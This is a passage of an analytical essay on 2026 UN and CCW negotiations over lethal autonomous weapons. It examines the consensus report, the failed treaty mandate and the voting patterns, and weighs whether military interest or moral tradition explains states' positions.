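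UN transcripts show that the UN group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted human control over them. In another UN transcript, Türkiye said it understood that the report's references to control and human judgement did not set a new legal standard or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the text this way can support it without changing anything its forces do. The consensus may therefore not reflect agreement on a standard, a possibility raised in the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?"

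The CCW's parties then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from states including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Three months earlier, the UN and the Red Cross had warned in an appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

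### Tradition or military interest?

A vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October gives some evidence about what divides states. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

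These five countries have no religious or philosophical tradition in common. Countries with similar traditions also took different sides in the wider debate. Egypt and Türkiye both have large Sunni Muslim majorities, but Egypt wanted negotiations to finish by a fixed date and Türkiye opposed any binding instrument. Belgium, a liberal democracy and an American ally, helped lead the campaign for a treaty along with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

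Regional groups also include countries from different traditions. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty in the Belén Communiqué of February 2023. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and members of the West African bloc ECOWAS, which includes mostly Muslim and mostly Christian countries, followed in April 2024. In September 2025, Brazil told the experts on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states.

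Military interest fits the votes better. The United States, Russia and Israel are developing weapons that a treaty might restrict, Belarus and North Korea are allies of Russia, and Türkiye exports armed drones. A small country without such weapons would give up little under a treaty and might be safer with one. Interest could therefore explain support as well as opposition, even though supporters usually give moral reasons. The American government's vote is also poor evidence of Americans' ethical views, given how Americans answered the nine-country survey.

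The fit is imperfect, since Norway has modern armed forces and belongs to the same alliance as the United States, yet asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. Voting for the resolution also committed a state to little, because "an instrument" need not be binding. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, far fewer than the 163 that had voted for the resolution. It would be more revealing if a state with an advanced weapons programme accepted a limit that put it at a disadvantage.

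Coeckelbergh suggests that where moral arguments fail, governments might still accept minimal rules out of self-interest, as Thomas Hobbes thought people would accept a government to escape constant conflict. In Rawls's terms this would be a truce. It could work if the major powers came to fear one another's autonomous weapons more than they valued their own, but it would end if that fear faded.

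States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where no opponent has a veto, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could agree on a stricter standard of human control and apply it to their own forces and arms exports. But the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, two of the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, unless they joined.
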